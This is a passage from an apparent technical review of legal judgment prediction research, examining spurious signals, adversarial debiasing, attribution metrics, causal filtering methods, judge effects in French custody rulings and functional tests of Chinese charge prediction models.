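LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log( p(t | y) ÷ p(t) )

The logarithm is large when the word is much more common in cases with that outcome than in cases generally. A word that occurs in only three cases, all of them violations, would score highly on the logarithm alone. Multiplying by p(t, y), which reflects how often the word and the outcome occur together, lowers the scores of such rare words.

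Ichim then sorted the list into genuine and spurious words. She counted a word as genuine if it could, by itself, be part of a legal argument, judging by the everyday vocabulary of a human rights lawyer at the court. For the yes-or-no task, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". At least five of the eight could come from the stock sentence about the applicant and the lawyer.

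This took far less of the expert's time than annotating thousands of cases would have. For the yes-or-no task, it also seems to have found most of the distracting signals, since the trees' accuracy dropped sharply after the fifth round. For the task of predicting invoked provisions, removing words made little difference, because other words about policing or court proceedings could always take their place.

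For the other tasks, some of Ichim's choices are open to question. She marked "detained" and "investigation" as spurious for predicting which provisions the court found violated. But Article 5 protects against unlawful detention, and a state can violate the right to life just by failing to investigate a death. Her list for the version with known allegations includes the names of months. Dates are usually irrelevant, but they may decide a case about someone whom the police were allowed to hold for only three days. Even "represented" can be relevant, when the applicant had no lawyer at his trial.

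Few words are relevant in every case or irrelevant in every case. Annotators for *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a later study of disagreement between experts about the same court's cases, were instructed that relevance depends on how the facts fit together in the particular judgment. Sorting single words is quick because it ignores this context.

### Hiding them from the model

Santosh and colleagues deleted only the paragraph numbers from the text. They left in the spurious words and the clues to length and the respondent state, and used adversarial training intended to stop the model from using them.

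The network has an encoder F, which turns the text x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C, which predicts the outcome from that list. The researchers added a further small network, called a discriminator, for each attribute they wanted to hide. One discriminator tries to identify the respondent state from the encoder's list, another the number of sentences (grouped into ranges), and a third which of the spurious words occur in the text. Each discriminator Dₖ learns by minimising its own error:

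L( Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ )

Here yₖ is the true value of the attribute, such as "Italy", and L is the loss, which is larger the further the prediction is from the truth. The encoder and the classifier are trained together to minimise

L( C(F(x)), y ) − Σₖ λₖ L( Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ )

The first term is the error in predicting the outcome y. The sum covers the discriminators' errors, and the minus sign means that larger errors lower the encoder's loss. The weight λₖ sets how much hiding attribute k counts relative to predicting the outcome.

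Suppose that a small increase in one of the encoder's parameters would reduce the outcome error by 0.2 units and the state discriminator's error by 0.5, because the parameter helps to encode the country. With λ = 1, the objective would change by −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so training decreases the parameter, even though this raises the outcome error. With λ = 0.1, the change would be −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so training increases the parameter, even though this makes the country easier to identify.

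A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and each discriminator lets the whole model train at once. During prediction, the layer passes the encoder's output on unchanged. When the error signal travels back through the network to update the parameters, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The discriminator therefore learns to detect the attribute, while the reversed signal trains the encoder to make the attribute harder to detect.

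The researchers trained one model for each hidden attribute and a full model that hid all three. All of these models used text without paragraph numbers.

### Measuring where a model looks

To see whether the models now relied on better evidence, Santosh and colleagues compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with the paragraphs an expert considered relevant. For the yes-or-no task, Ichim marked 25 cases from the validation set and 25 from the test set. Each group contained 20 violations and five inadmissible cases, so neither included a case that the court had examined and rejected. For the other tasks, the researchers used 50 LexGLUE test cases from an earlier project, in which the expert had marked paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations. They assumed that the same paragraphs would matter to the court's decision.

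They estimated influence with *integrated gradients*. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one input number changed slightly. At the actual text it can be misleading, because a model that is already certain may barely react to small changes, even in a decisive word. Integrated gradients instead follow a path from an empty input x′, usually all zeros, to the real input x, and add up the gradients along the way:

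IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ da

Here f is the model's output, xᵢ is one of the numbers representing the text, and a runs from 0 (the empty text) to 1 (the real text). The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and empty texts. The researchers combined the scores of the words in each paragraph and adjusted for the paragraph's length.

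They then calculated *precision@Oracle*, the share of the model's k highest-scoring paragraphs that the expert had also marked, where k is the number of paragraphs the expert marked in that case. If the expert marked nine of a case's 30 paragraphs and four of those were in the model's top nine, the model would score 44%. Picking nine paragraphs at random would score 30% on average, the same as the share that the expert marked, so a score is hard to interpret without this random baseline.

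The table gives the average precision@Oracle as a percentage. The p-values compare the full method with the model changed only by removing paragraph numbers.

| | Any violation, validation | Any violation, test | Provisions invoked | Provisions violated | Violated, allegations known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.67 | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Baseline | 39.04 | 29.73 | 39.07 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
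| Numbers removed | 41.81 | 31.53 | 41.47 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
| Full method | 44.42 | 34.48 | 44.84 | 45.95 | 44.91 |
| p-value | 0.164 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

On the yes-or-no test set, the baseline predicted outcomes with a macro-F1 of 81, but its choice of paragraphs agreed with the expert's only 1.5 points more often than chance. The standard errors are about three points, so by this measure its choice was indistinguishable from a random one.

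The full method had the highest alignment in every column, and each of the three single-attribute models also beat the model with only the numbers removed. This pattern is unlikely to be pure noise. But the gains are small. The full method covers 9 to 15% of the distance from random choice to complete agreement with the expert, and its alignment never reaches 50%. Complete agreement is not a realistic target, since two experts would not mark exactly the same paragraphs either.

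Three of the five p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Dividing the threshold by five to correct for the five comparisons leaves only the result for violated provisions significant.

### Prediction scores and the expert's ratings

Hiding the distracting signals did little harm to accuracy. The full method's macro-F1 was 0.3 points higher than the baseline's on the yes-or-no task and 1.0 higher when the model was given the allegations. It was 1.7 points lower for invoked provisions and 0.7 lower for violated ones.

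Santosh and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which counts as negative examples for each provision only the cases where the applicant invoked it and lost. Recognising the topic doesn't help on this score, because every case has the right topic. The full method scored 1.6 points above the baseline when the model was given the allegations (60.6 against 59.0) and 1.6 points below it when the model was not (53.7 against 55.3). If the method had made the models better at telling successful complaints from unsuccessful ones, both scores should have risen.

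Ichim also looked at 40 cases from the version with known allegations, half of them with a violation. For each case she saw two copies of the text in random order, one highlighted according to the full method and the other according to the model with only the numbers removed, and rated both on a scale from −2 to 2. The full method averaged 0.55 on whether the highlighted words were sufficient to arrive at the prediction, compared with 0.15 for the other model. It averaged 0.63 on how free the highlighting was from irrelevant words, compared with 0.48. There is no significance test for these differences, and Ichim had also chosen the words to hide.

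The expert's comments are more informative than the averages. The simpler model tended to highlight isolated words, many of which had also appeared in the decision trees. It also tended to highlight the first words of sentences, which the researchers interpreted as a way of counting sentences. The full method highlighted longer passages and picked out words that together pointed to the outcome, even when they were far apart. But when a sentence contained one word pointing to a violation and another pointing against it, it seemed to highlight only one of them.

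### Did the models stop using the signals?

All of these alignment results depend on integrated gradients identifying what a model uses. Namazov and colleagues tested this on Strasbourg cases with a very similar hierarchical Legal-BERT model. They first kept only the words that a method ranked highest and measured how much of the model's confidence in its prediction remained. On their scale, integrated gradients scored 0.26 and randomly chosen words scored 0.25. They then removed the highest-ranked words instead and measured the loss of confidence. Integrated gradients scored 0.43, slightly below the 0.45 for random words. It did better, at least at first, when they retrained the model after removing the words. The results may not carry over fully because they tested short strings of words rather than whole paragraphs, but they make it unclear how much a few points of precision@Oracle mean.

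Weak measurement alone would not favour the full method on every task. But adversarial training might change how the scores are spread over the text without changing what the model relies on. The longer highlighted passages are consistent with both this explanation and a real improvement.

The researchers' clearest evidence of the problem was that adding "represented" to a case could reverse a prediction. They could have checked the full method more directly by repeating this test with it, since a model that no longer used the word should give the same answer with and without it, but they report no such test.

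It is also uncertain whether the encoder lost the hidden information. Each discriminator was a small network with 100 hidden units, trained at the same time as the encoder. If a discriminator can no longer identify the country, the encoder may have removed the information or stored it in a form that this network cannot read. One could test this by freezing the encoder and training new, larger networks, known as probes, to recover the country, the length and the spurious words. If a probe succeeded, the classifier might be able to use the information too. The country would be especially hard to erase because the names of towns, courts and statutes all reveal it.

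Agreement with an expert also doesn't establish that a model will hold up when the data changes. The only such change the researchers tested was deleting paragraph numbers from the test cases, and they did this only for the baseline. Better alignment may well make a model more robust, but to show this they would have had to compare the models on cases where the old signals no longer work. An obvious choice would be a test set without inadmissible cases. Such a set could be drawn from the collection that Namazov and colleagues built, which contains 1,573 cases in which the court examined the complaint and found no violation, and 15,221 with violations. Their model, trained and tested on a balanced part of the collection, had an F1 of 0.77.

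Santosh and colleagues suspect that their models shifted to other spurious signals, which would be subtler and harder even for an expert to spot.

### Is the respondent state always irrelevant?

They hid the respondent state because a judge's finding of a violation should not depend on which government is accused. A year earlier, Medvedeva and colleagues had left the names of countries and places in their data. They argued that some states are notorious for violating particular rights, that the judges know this, and that a system that forecasts decisions should have the same information. They accepted that removing names makes sense for a system that decides cases.

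A model would pick up on the state because a few states account for a large share of the judgments. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Overview 1959-2019* (2020), about 40% of all its judgments had concerned Turkey, Russia or Italy. Many of these cases resemble one another, since much of the court's work consists of repetitive applications. These usually indicate a systemic failure in the national legal order, as Pavlovski points out in *The Legal Method and Structure of the Decisions*. Three judges can decide them in a shortened procedure on the basis of settled case law. The court also has a special procedure, the pilot judgment, for an application that reveals a structural problem likely to produce similar applications.

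Suppose the court has held that prisoners in a certain country have no effective way of complaining about overcrowding. A lawyer would rightly start from that finding when assessing a new application from a prisoner there. But the national law at the time is what matters legally, and the country's name is only a proxy for it. If parliament created a proper remedy, a model that had learned to rely on the name would go on predicting violations.

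Adversarial training cannot make this distinction. It penalises the encoder for any information that helps to identify the country, including information about overcrowded prisons if these are typical of a few states. The results weakly suggest that this removes useful information. On all four tasks, the model that hid only the country had a macro-F1 0.3 to 2.0 points lower than the model with just the numbers removed, whereas hiding length improved the score on three. It might be better to hide the country's name and give the model the relevant history separately, for example whether an earlier judgment had found a structural problem and whether the state had since dealt with it.

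For some questions, the respondent state is itself relevant. When the court awards compensation for suffering, it considers economic circumstances in the country concerned. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, therefore gave their models the respondent state and its GDP per person when predicting the size of these awards. It would be wrong to test such models by changing the country and requiring the same prediction.

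### A second look at the judgment-based scores

In the previous section, models did much better with the final facts than with the communicated cases. Given the mixture of documents that Santosh's group found, a difference between types of document may help explain that gap, along with hindsight and missing information. This explanation is an inference from how the two groups describe their data, and neither group tested it.

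Medvedeva and colleagues also counted inadmissible applications as non-violations, but only those the court had rejected on their merits. They don't say how many there were, but we can make a rough estimate. Their 2019 test set contains 311 violations and 229 non-violations. The court has found at least one violation in 84% of its judgments since 1959, and at that rate there would be about 59 judgments finding no violation for every 311 finding one. The remaining 170 or so non-violations, about three quarters of the total, may therefore have been inadmissibility decisions. The proportion is similar in Chalkidis and colleagues' data. The estimate could be well off, because cases with a communicated document are not a random sample of the court's work.

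If the facts in those decisions began with the usual sentence about the applicant and the lawyer, a model could have used it to recognise them. The neural networks could have done this easily, since they received only the beginning of each text, where the sentence would be. The SVM processed the whole text, and its preference for longer phrases in the final facts would fit a reliance on stock wording. The communicated cases offered no such clue because they are all the same type of document, whether the court later gave judgment or declared the application inadmissible.

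The group's check on text length would have missed this, because they shortened the final facts only in the middle.

A document-type signal might also explain why the scores collapsed in 2020, if the court changed how it drafts judgments around that time. If it had moved the applicant's details into the facts section, for example, or started the facts at a lower paragraph number, judgments would have begun to look like the older inadmissibility decisions. A model relying on the difference between the two would then label many violations "no violation", still identify the real non-violations, and do no worse on the communicated cases. The 2020 results fit this pattern, since H-BERT missed most of the violations but still found 92% of the non-violations.

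However, Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in the documents' format and reported finding none. They may also have removed the opening sentence or the paragraph numbers when they extracted the facts. Because they published their data with judgments and admissibility decisions in separate groups, other researchers could settle the matter by repeating the comparison with judgments alone. If the gap between the final facts and the communicated cases became much smaller, document type would account for part of the original gap. It would be quicker to compare how often "represented" appears in the facts of judgments from 2019 and from 2020.

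## Legal-BERT's reliance on function words and the causal remedies

Santosh and colleagues relied on a human expert to decide which signals a model should ignore. A group of computer scientists, mostly at Fudan and Tsinghua universities, tried to automate that decision. They began with signs that Legal-BERT, one of the strongest models on the Strasbourg cases, was reacting to brackets and the word "the".

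### A bracket that changed the prediction

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, gave Legal-BERT case facts containing the phrase "[the first applicant]", and the model predicted no violation. When they masked the opening bracket (replaced it with a placeholder), the model predicted violations of Articles 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14. In another case, masking a single "the" changed the prediction from a violation of Article 3 to violations of Articles 3 and 5.

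To find out which words mattered in general, they masked the words one at a time and gave each word dᵢ in a text D the value

F(dᵢ) = o(D) − o(D′)

Here o is the model's score for the correct outcome and D′ is the text with dᵢ masked. A word has a high value if masking it lowers this score. They kept the top 5% of words in each test case and counted them. Full stops, commas, "the", "of" and "to" were among the most frequent.

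Two years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, reported that Legal-BERT kept 92.13% of its performance when it received only these words. Its micro-F1 was 66.7, compared with 72.4 for the full text. (Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all provisions, so common provisions count for more than in macro-F1.)

### What the 5% test can show

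The 92% figure is probably too high, because the selection used the correct answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proved that choosing words this way can leak the answer, so a model does better on the selected words than on the whole text. In the paper's example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and dropping "denies" could raise the patient's predicted chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

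Selecting words by the correct outcome can make even a useless model look accurate. Suppose a model classifies texts of 100 words, and each word adds or subtracts one point for "violation" at random. On full texts, the model is right about half the time. If the selection keeps five words that add a point when the case is a violation, and five that subtract one when it isn't, the model is right almost every time, although no word has anything to do with the outcome. Chen and colleagues don't report results for words selected by the model's own prediction, which would avoid this problem, or for a random 5% of words, which would provide a baseline.

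The list of words is also weaker evidence than it seems. Full stops and "the" are the most common items in any English text, so they would top even a randomly selected list. A random selection would also have the same frequency distribution as the training texts, so that match doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model had absorbed an imbalance in the data. Their counts would show a preference for function words only if these were more common among the selected words than in the texts.

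Even a small selection can include content words. In a text of 2,500 words, 5% is 125 words, which may well include "detention" or "hearing". As the previous section showed, recognising the topic is enough to predict many of the violated provisions.

A model may also use punctuation to store information about the words around it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from a language model's internal representation of a single word or punctuation mark. This worked best for punctuation and words like "the", and worst for nouns. Removing common function words lowered one Llama model's accuracy on exam questions from 43.0% to 36.5%. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that the later layers of GPT-2 could answer questions from the full stops and question marks alone, but that this effect was much weaker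 in two newer models. If Legal-BERT works similarly, masking a full stop may disturb what the model has stored about a whole sentence. That could explain why punctuation gets high values in a full text, but not the 92%, since a full stop cannot store words that the researchers have already deleted.

### Four variables and 25 rules

Chen and colleagues use a causal model to explain the problem. In it, C is the information that legally decides the case, and N is everything else that shapes the text, such as grammar, writing habits and irrelevant personal details. C causes the judgment, Y, and C and N together produce the text, T. The prediction model has to predict Y from T alone.

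Their example is a text saying that Bob, a 47-year-old white European man, robbed Alice of her car. The robbery is C, and N includes Bob's age, race and sex as well as the function words. Grammar links C and N, since "robbed Alice" requires an "of" before the car. The mix of cases can also link them. Chen and colleagues suppose that male robbers cause serious harm more often, so that sex correlates with the sentence imposed.

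Suppose, for instance, that 40 of 80 male robbers and 5 of 20 female robbers seriously injure someone, and that the court gives a long sentence exactly when there is a serious injury. Half of the men and a quarter of the women then receive long sentences. Knowing a robber's sex doesn't help predict the sentence if we already know whether there was a serious injury. But a judgment can describe an injury in many ways, while a pronoun always indicates the robber's sex, so sex may be easier for a model to use.

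Chen and colleagues write that under the rule of law N must be independent of Y. The example contradicts this claim if it is read literally, because sex and sentence are correlated. Their argument instead requires that N make no difference to Y once C is fixed.

There are 25 ways to draw arrows between C, N and Y without creating a loop, and Chen and colleagues treat each as a rule that a model might learn. They count 11 that fit the training data equally well. Only one of these uses C alone, and an ordinary test set can't distinguish it from the other ten because C and N are correlated there too. The count doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each rule, which depends on the data and the model.

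### Filtering the text and restricting attention

Both of their remedies start with *open information extraction*, which turns a sentence into triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as "she – had been entitled to – reimbursement". A second program works out that "she" is "the first applicant" and merges the two. The researchers also merge phrases with similar wording and drop triplets that largely repeat earlier ones. This produces a graph with subjects and objects as nodes and predicates as edges. The researchers assume this graph contains a higher proportion of C than the original text.

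The first remedy, CIESAM, changes the input. It converts the graph back into a sequence of words, starting from the phrases that occur most often, and mixes the numerical representation of this sequence, X_g, with that of the original text, X:

βX + (1 − β)X_g

Legal-BERT then makes its prediction from the mixture. It would use only the original text with β = 1 and only the graph with β = 0. Any value above zero lets some of N back in, but protects against losing facts that the extraction missed.

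CASAM instead changes *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each word's representation should draw on every other word. Attention calculates a score for each pair of words and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. CASAM replaces the score S with

S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S × A)

where A is 1 if the graph links the two words and 0 if it does not. Linked pairs keep their score, and the others have theirs multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two pairs both have a score of 2 and would receive equal weight. If α is 0.5 and only one pair is linked, the scores become 2 and 1, and the weights 73% and 27%.

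However, the formula can give unlinked pairs more weight instead of less, because attention scores can be negative. If both pairs start at −2, the unlinked one rises to −1 and receives 73% of the weight. Even α = 0 would only set its score to zero, which still gives it some weight. The method therefore only shifts the weights, sometimes towards the words it should suppress, although Chen and colleagues say that it blocks irrelevant information. They also recommend a higher α when the extraction is more accurate, which seems backwards, because a higher α makes less use of the extraction.

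### Scores, ordinary and under attack

They tested both methods on the LexGLUE version of the Strasbourg cases, predicting either the provisions the court found violated or those the applicant invoked. They also used LEDGAR, a set of 80,000 contract clauses that a model sorts into 100 categories. The eight baselines included a word-count classifier and several transformers. The table includes three of these baselines.

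| Task and measure | Word counts with SVM | DeBERTa | Legal-BERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions violated, micro-F1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Provisions violated, macro-F1 | 51.7 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Provisions invoked, micro-F1 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Provisions invoked, macro-F1 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Contract clauses, micro-F1 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
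| Contract clauses, macro-F1 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

Both methods beat every baseline by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but the researchers don't report how much scores vary between training runs. They also used a second Legal-BERT encoder for the graph text, so the improvement could come from the larger model or the shortened text rather than the causal filtering. A control with randomly drawn graphs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

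For the robustness test, legal experts suggested eight small edits that should never or almost never change the judgment. Six mask a single item: any word, a function word, a punctuation mark, an auxiliary verb, an article or a preposition. The other two remove a paragraph number or the dot after it. The experts exempted "of" and "for", which can indicate ownership or purpose. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed under some of these edits.

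| Edit | Legal-BERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word, provisions violated | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Function word, provisions violated | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Punctuation mark, provisions violated | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Paragraph number, provisions violated | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Any word, contract clauses | 11.27 | 9.09 | 10.35 |

Legal-BERT was already very stable under these edits on the Strasbourg cases. The 2022 paper states that irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of the model's judgments, but the paper's results for violated provisions are all below 0.4%. The 2024 version gives the figure as "at most 11.27%", which comes from the contract clauses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that masking a word such as "agriculture" in those clauses may remove the only evidence of the category. CIESAM was less stable than Legal-BERT under all eight edits when predicting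 violated provisions, but more stable under most of them when predicting invoked ones.

The bracket example is consistent with these low rates. A long case has thousands of words to mask, so a search will find some dramatic reversals even if only two edits in a thousand have any effect. Editing one word in thousands is also a mild test, yet Longformer, a transformer for long documents, changed 18% of its predictions of violated provisions when one word was missing.

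The result for paragraph numbers contrasts with the collapse that Santosh and colleagues saw when they deleted the numbers. Most of the difference probably arises because LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so the numbers no longer separate two types of document.

### Grammar and legal relevance

Open information extraction finds grammatical structure but does not represent the law. It treats "Bob is a 47-year-old white man" and "Bob robbed Alice" as equally valid triplets. It can also omit words that are grammatically minor but legally decisive. If the police did not promptly tell a detainee why they had arrested him, the case may depend on "not" and "promptly", but a tool that reduces the sentence to "police – tell – detainee" would drop both words.

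Chen and colleagues' illustration of their method has a similar gap. In the source text, a Romanian authority had refused to reimburse the applicant for a psychological examination. The graph shows that she had been entitled to the money but omits the refusal, which is the part a human rights lawyer would look for. The drawing may be simplified, but the researchers concede that their tools cannot cleanly separate N from C.

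They also found that CASAM relied more on content words than Legal-BERT did, and took this as a sign that it was learning causal information. Their chart of influential words includes "school", "detention" and "hearing", but also "Ankara" and "Vilnius". These city names are content words, but they mainly identify the respondent state, one of the signals that Santosh and colleagues tried to hide.

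### A language model as the legal filter

In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) try to add legal knowledge to the filter. A keyword program extracts candidate terms from the case descriptions, and the researchers sample 150 of them in a way that gives rare terms a chance of being chosen. A large language model, with entries from a legal dictionary in its prompt, then selects the terms that relate to the elements of the charges and discards names, places and dates. A clustering step merges synonyms such as "steal" and "pilfer".

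Next, a causal discovery algorithm called GFCI tests which of these factors occur together and which stop being related once others are known. These patterns often don't determine which way a causal arrow points. For example, if forged documents and lost money are related only through a victim's misplaced trust, the data fit both the chain forgery → trust → loss and its reverse. For links that the algorithm cannot orient at all, the researchers give the language model the two factors and relevant legal texts, and it selects a direction or no direct link. They assign most of the probability to its selection and a little to the alternatives. They also forbid arrows from charges to facts.

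They then sample many complete graphs and estimate how strongly each factor affects each charge, by comparing cases that have the factor with otherwise similar cases that lack it. Graphs that fit the data better count for more. Finally, they train a small transformer, ALBERT, with the loss

L = L_cross + λ Σ (aᵢ − gᵢ)²

L_cross is the usual prediction error, aᵢ is the attention the model gives to word i, and gᵢ is the estimated causal strength of that word's factor. The added term penalises the model when its attention to words is out of proportion to these estimated strengths.

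The method was 89.3% accurate on 30,183 Chinese criminal cases with easily confused charges, such as fraud and extortion, compared with 88.5% for plain BERT and 86.2% for CASAM. It also had the highest score on the four other datasets, which cover legal events, questions from the public, contract clauses and sentences that overrule a precedent. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points. CASAM did worse than plain BERT on three of the five datasets, so its advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments does not seem to carry over to other data.

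The parts of the method depend on one another. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy on the criminal cases to below that of plain BERT: 87.3% without the language model's filtering of terms, 87.9% without the legal texts and 86.2% without the attention penalty. Liang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that was missing for CASAM, replacing the links chosen by the language model with the same number of random ones. Accuracy fell for all five groups of charges.

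The evidence for robustness is weaker. The estimated effects stayed stable when Liang and colleagues added a random confounder to the graph or repeated the estimates on part of the data, and fell to nearly zero when they replaced a factor with random noise. This is how valid estimates should behave, but a stock phrase that reliably accompanies a charge would pass all three checks too. Liang and colleagues did not edit the case texts to see whether predictions changed.

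The choice of algorithm may also affect the graph. *Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?* (2026) reports that each algorithm found a different set of causal relationships in 150 homicide cases annotated with 17 legal concepts. It proposes having legal experts correct the graphs, which brings back the human work these methods were meant to save.

### Testing whether the judge matters

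All of these methods assume that the law and the facts fix the outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly argue that the relationship between facts and judgments must be stable whoever decides, because every judge has to follow the rules. Guillaume Zambrano, a law lecturer at Nîmes, tested this assumption in *The Judge Variable* (2025), using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. He chose this area because the Civil Code lists what judges may consider but not how to weigh it. The child went to the mother in 67% of the rulings, to the father in 22%, and to both in 10%.

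The language model Llama 3.3 extracted features from each judgment, including what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse or neglect, and practical matters such as housing. Zambrano trained a separate "specialist" model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a "generalist" model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. He repeated this with three standard algorithms.

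On each judge's held-out rulings, the specialist model beat the generalist for all 13 judges with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and for nine of 13 with each of the other two algorithms. With random forests, its average lead was about five points of macro-F1, even though the generalist had at least 14 times as much training data. If judges were interchangeable, the generalist should have done better because it had more data.

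The specialists' lead could also come from siblings being split between the training and test data. Each child counts as a separate ruling, and the 13 judges' 6,962 rulings come from only 3,807 cases. Zambrano set aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing and describes no step to keep siblings together. A specialist may therefore have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, where the features and outcome would usually be the same. The generalist did not have this advantage on these judges' cases.

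Most of the judges also sat in a single court, so a specialist could have learned about local families, lawyers or drafting habits. Comparing each specialist with a model trained on other judges of the same court would be a better test.

The individual scores are also unreliable. Zambrano highlights a specialist with a macro-F1 of 92.9, but its test set had 63 rulings, only seven of them for shared residence. In a second run with the same algorithm and different class balancing, this judge's specialist scored 86.5 and the generalist 88.6. The patterns were not always specific to one judge, either. A random forest trained on the rulings of a judge who sat in Caen and Lyon scored 86.7 on the rulings of a judge in Nancy, while the Nancy judge's own model scored 83.5.

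Other studies report findings similar to Zambrano's. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.5% of the variability in asylum decisions to partisanship. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also tests models of individual judges on their colleagues' cases, and finds that some models transfer poorly, while other judges seem to follow similar patterns. Zambrano mentions an earlier experiment in which the judges' surnames alone predicted Strasbourg decisions with 65% accuracy. That result is harder to interpret because the judge elected for the respondent state normally sits on the case, so the surnames partly reveal the country.

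The judge probably affects the outcome where the law leaves wide discretion, but Zambrano's design cannot show how large the effect is.

### A cause that is not a permissible reason

Whether something causes an outcome and whether a court may rely on it are separate questions. One could test whether the judge affects the outcome by giving the same file to a different judge, and random assignment of cases approximates this experiment. Renumbering the file's paragraphs would not change the outcome, so the paragraph numbers are not a cause. A reason is permissible if the court could state it openly in the judgment. No court could write that a child will live with her father because a particular judge heard the appeal, so the judge's identity is not a permissible reason even if it affects the outcome.

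A judge's identity is therefore a shortcut, since it predicts the outcome without being a legal reason, but unlike a paragraph number, it may also be a true cause. In Zambrano's random forests, practical matters accounted for 9% to 31% of feature importance, depending on the judge. Each ruling may still be lawful, because two judges can weigh housing and schooling differently within the limits of the Civil Code and reach different results. But the only reason one weighting applies to a parent's case rather than the other is the assignment of the judge.

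Some permissible reasons also seem to add little to the models' predictions. Abuse and neglect are plainly permissible reasons, yet removing the parents' behaviour from the data hardly changed the models' scores. Findings of abuse or neglect are rare in these cases, and they may influence the outcome through what the parents ask for.

Adding the judge to Chen and colleagues' diagram undermines part of their argument, because a judge who both influences the outcome and writes the text is a confounder. Writing habits, which belong to N, would correlate with the outcome even among cases with identical legal facts. Function words are among the best clues to who wrote a text, so a model that uses them might be using real information about the judge. This is less likely in Strasbourg, where court staff do much of the drafting.

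Medvedeva and colleagues' argument about country names also applies to judges. A system that forecasts decisions should use the judge's identity, but one that helps to make decisions should not. Deleting the judge's name is not enough for a system that helps to make decisions, however. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020) points out that models trained on judges' decisions can be expected to inherit the judges' biases, and a generalist model still learns the average habits of the judges in its data.

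A forecast based on the judge's name would be illegal in France, where the law has since 2019 prohibited reusing judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Penalties run up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. Zambrano complied by replacing the names with random dictionary words before linking them to outcomes. The ban keeps litigants from using the judge's identity in a forecast, but it doesn't reduce the judge's influence on the result, and it makes that influence harder for researchers to measure.

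## Functional tests of Chinese charge and sentence prediction

Chen and colleagues tested robustness only with edits that should leave the prediction unchanged. Two groups in China have also written tests that change the facts so that the charge or sentence should change too. Chinese criminal law suits this kind of testing because it lists the elements of each crime and ties ranges of punishment to factors such as the amount stolen or the degree of injury.

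### Knives, batons and closed roads

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the Four Elements Theory, which nearly all Chinese criminal judges use to justify their decisions. Under this theory, a crime requires a subject (someone who can bear criminal responsibility), an object (the interest the law protects), harmful conduct and a mental state. For theft, these are a person aged at least 16, public or private property, stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly, and intent to take possession illegally.

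They derived three principles for a trustworthy model. It should be *selective*, recognising the parts of the text that concern the four elements. It should be *sensitive* enough to tell apart two charges that differ in only one element. And it should respect the *presumption of innocence* by predicting a conviction only when all four elements are present. They tested five models, including BERT and Lawformer, a transformer pre-trained on Chinese legal cases. On ordinary test cases, the models predicted the right charge 82 to 91% of the time.

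To test the first principle, two law graduates labelled every sentence in 685 cases with the elements it concerned. The researchers trained a simple probe to predict these labels from each model's internal representation of the sentence. The F1 scores ranged from 51 to 85 depending on the charge and model, compared with 19 to 27 for random labels, and An and colleagues concluded that the models were selective. But BERT and Lawformer scored higher on all seven charges before they were trained to predict charges. The test therefore seems to measure general language understanding, and it can't show that a model uses the information to predict charges.

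The training also taught the models a shortcut. Failing to repay money is usually part of the crime of misappropriating funds, and the trained Lawformer treated any mention of it that way, regardless of context. It did so even in a case where the defendant failed to repay the money after the investigation had begun, when repayment no longer affected the charge.

An and colleagues tested sensitivity by rewriting 200 cases for each of three pairs of charges. Snatching someone's property is forcible seizure, but it becomes robbery if the offender is armed. When the researchers added that the defendant had a knife, BERT kept the old charge in only 14.5% of cases. When they added a baton instead, it kept the old charge in 88.0%. The weapons are legally equivalent here, but knives are much more common in such cases, so BERT had apparently learned to associate the word "knife" with robbery without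 learning the rule about weapons. In another pair, the charge depended on the type of road, since a fatal accident on a road closed to public traffic is negligent homicide and not a traffic offence. When the researchers moved the accidents to a road closed for construction, the models still predicted the traffic offence in 80 to 98% of cases.

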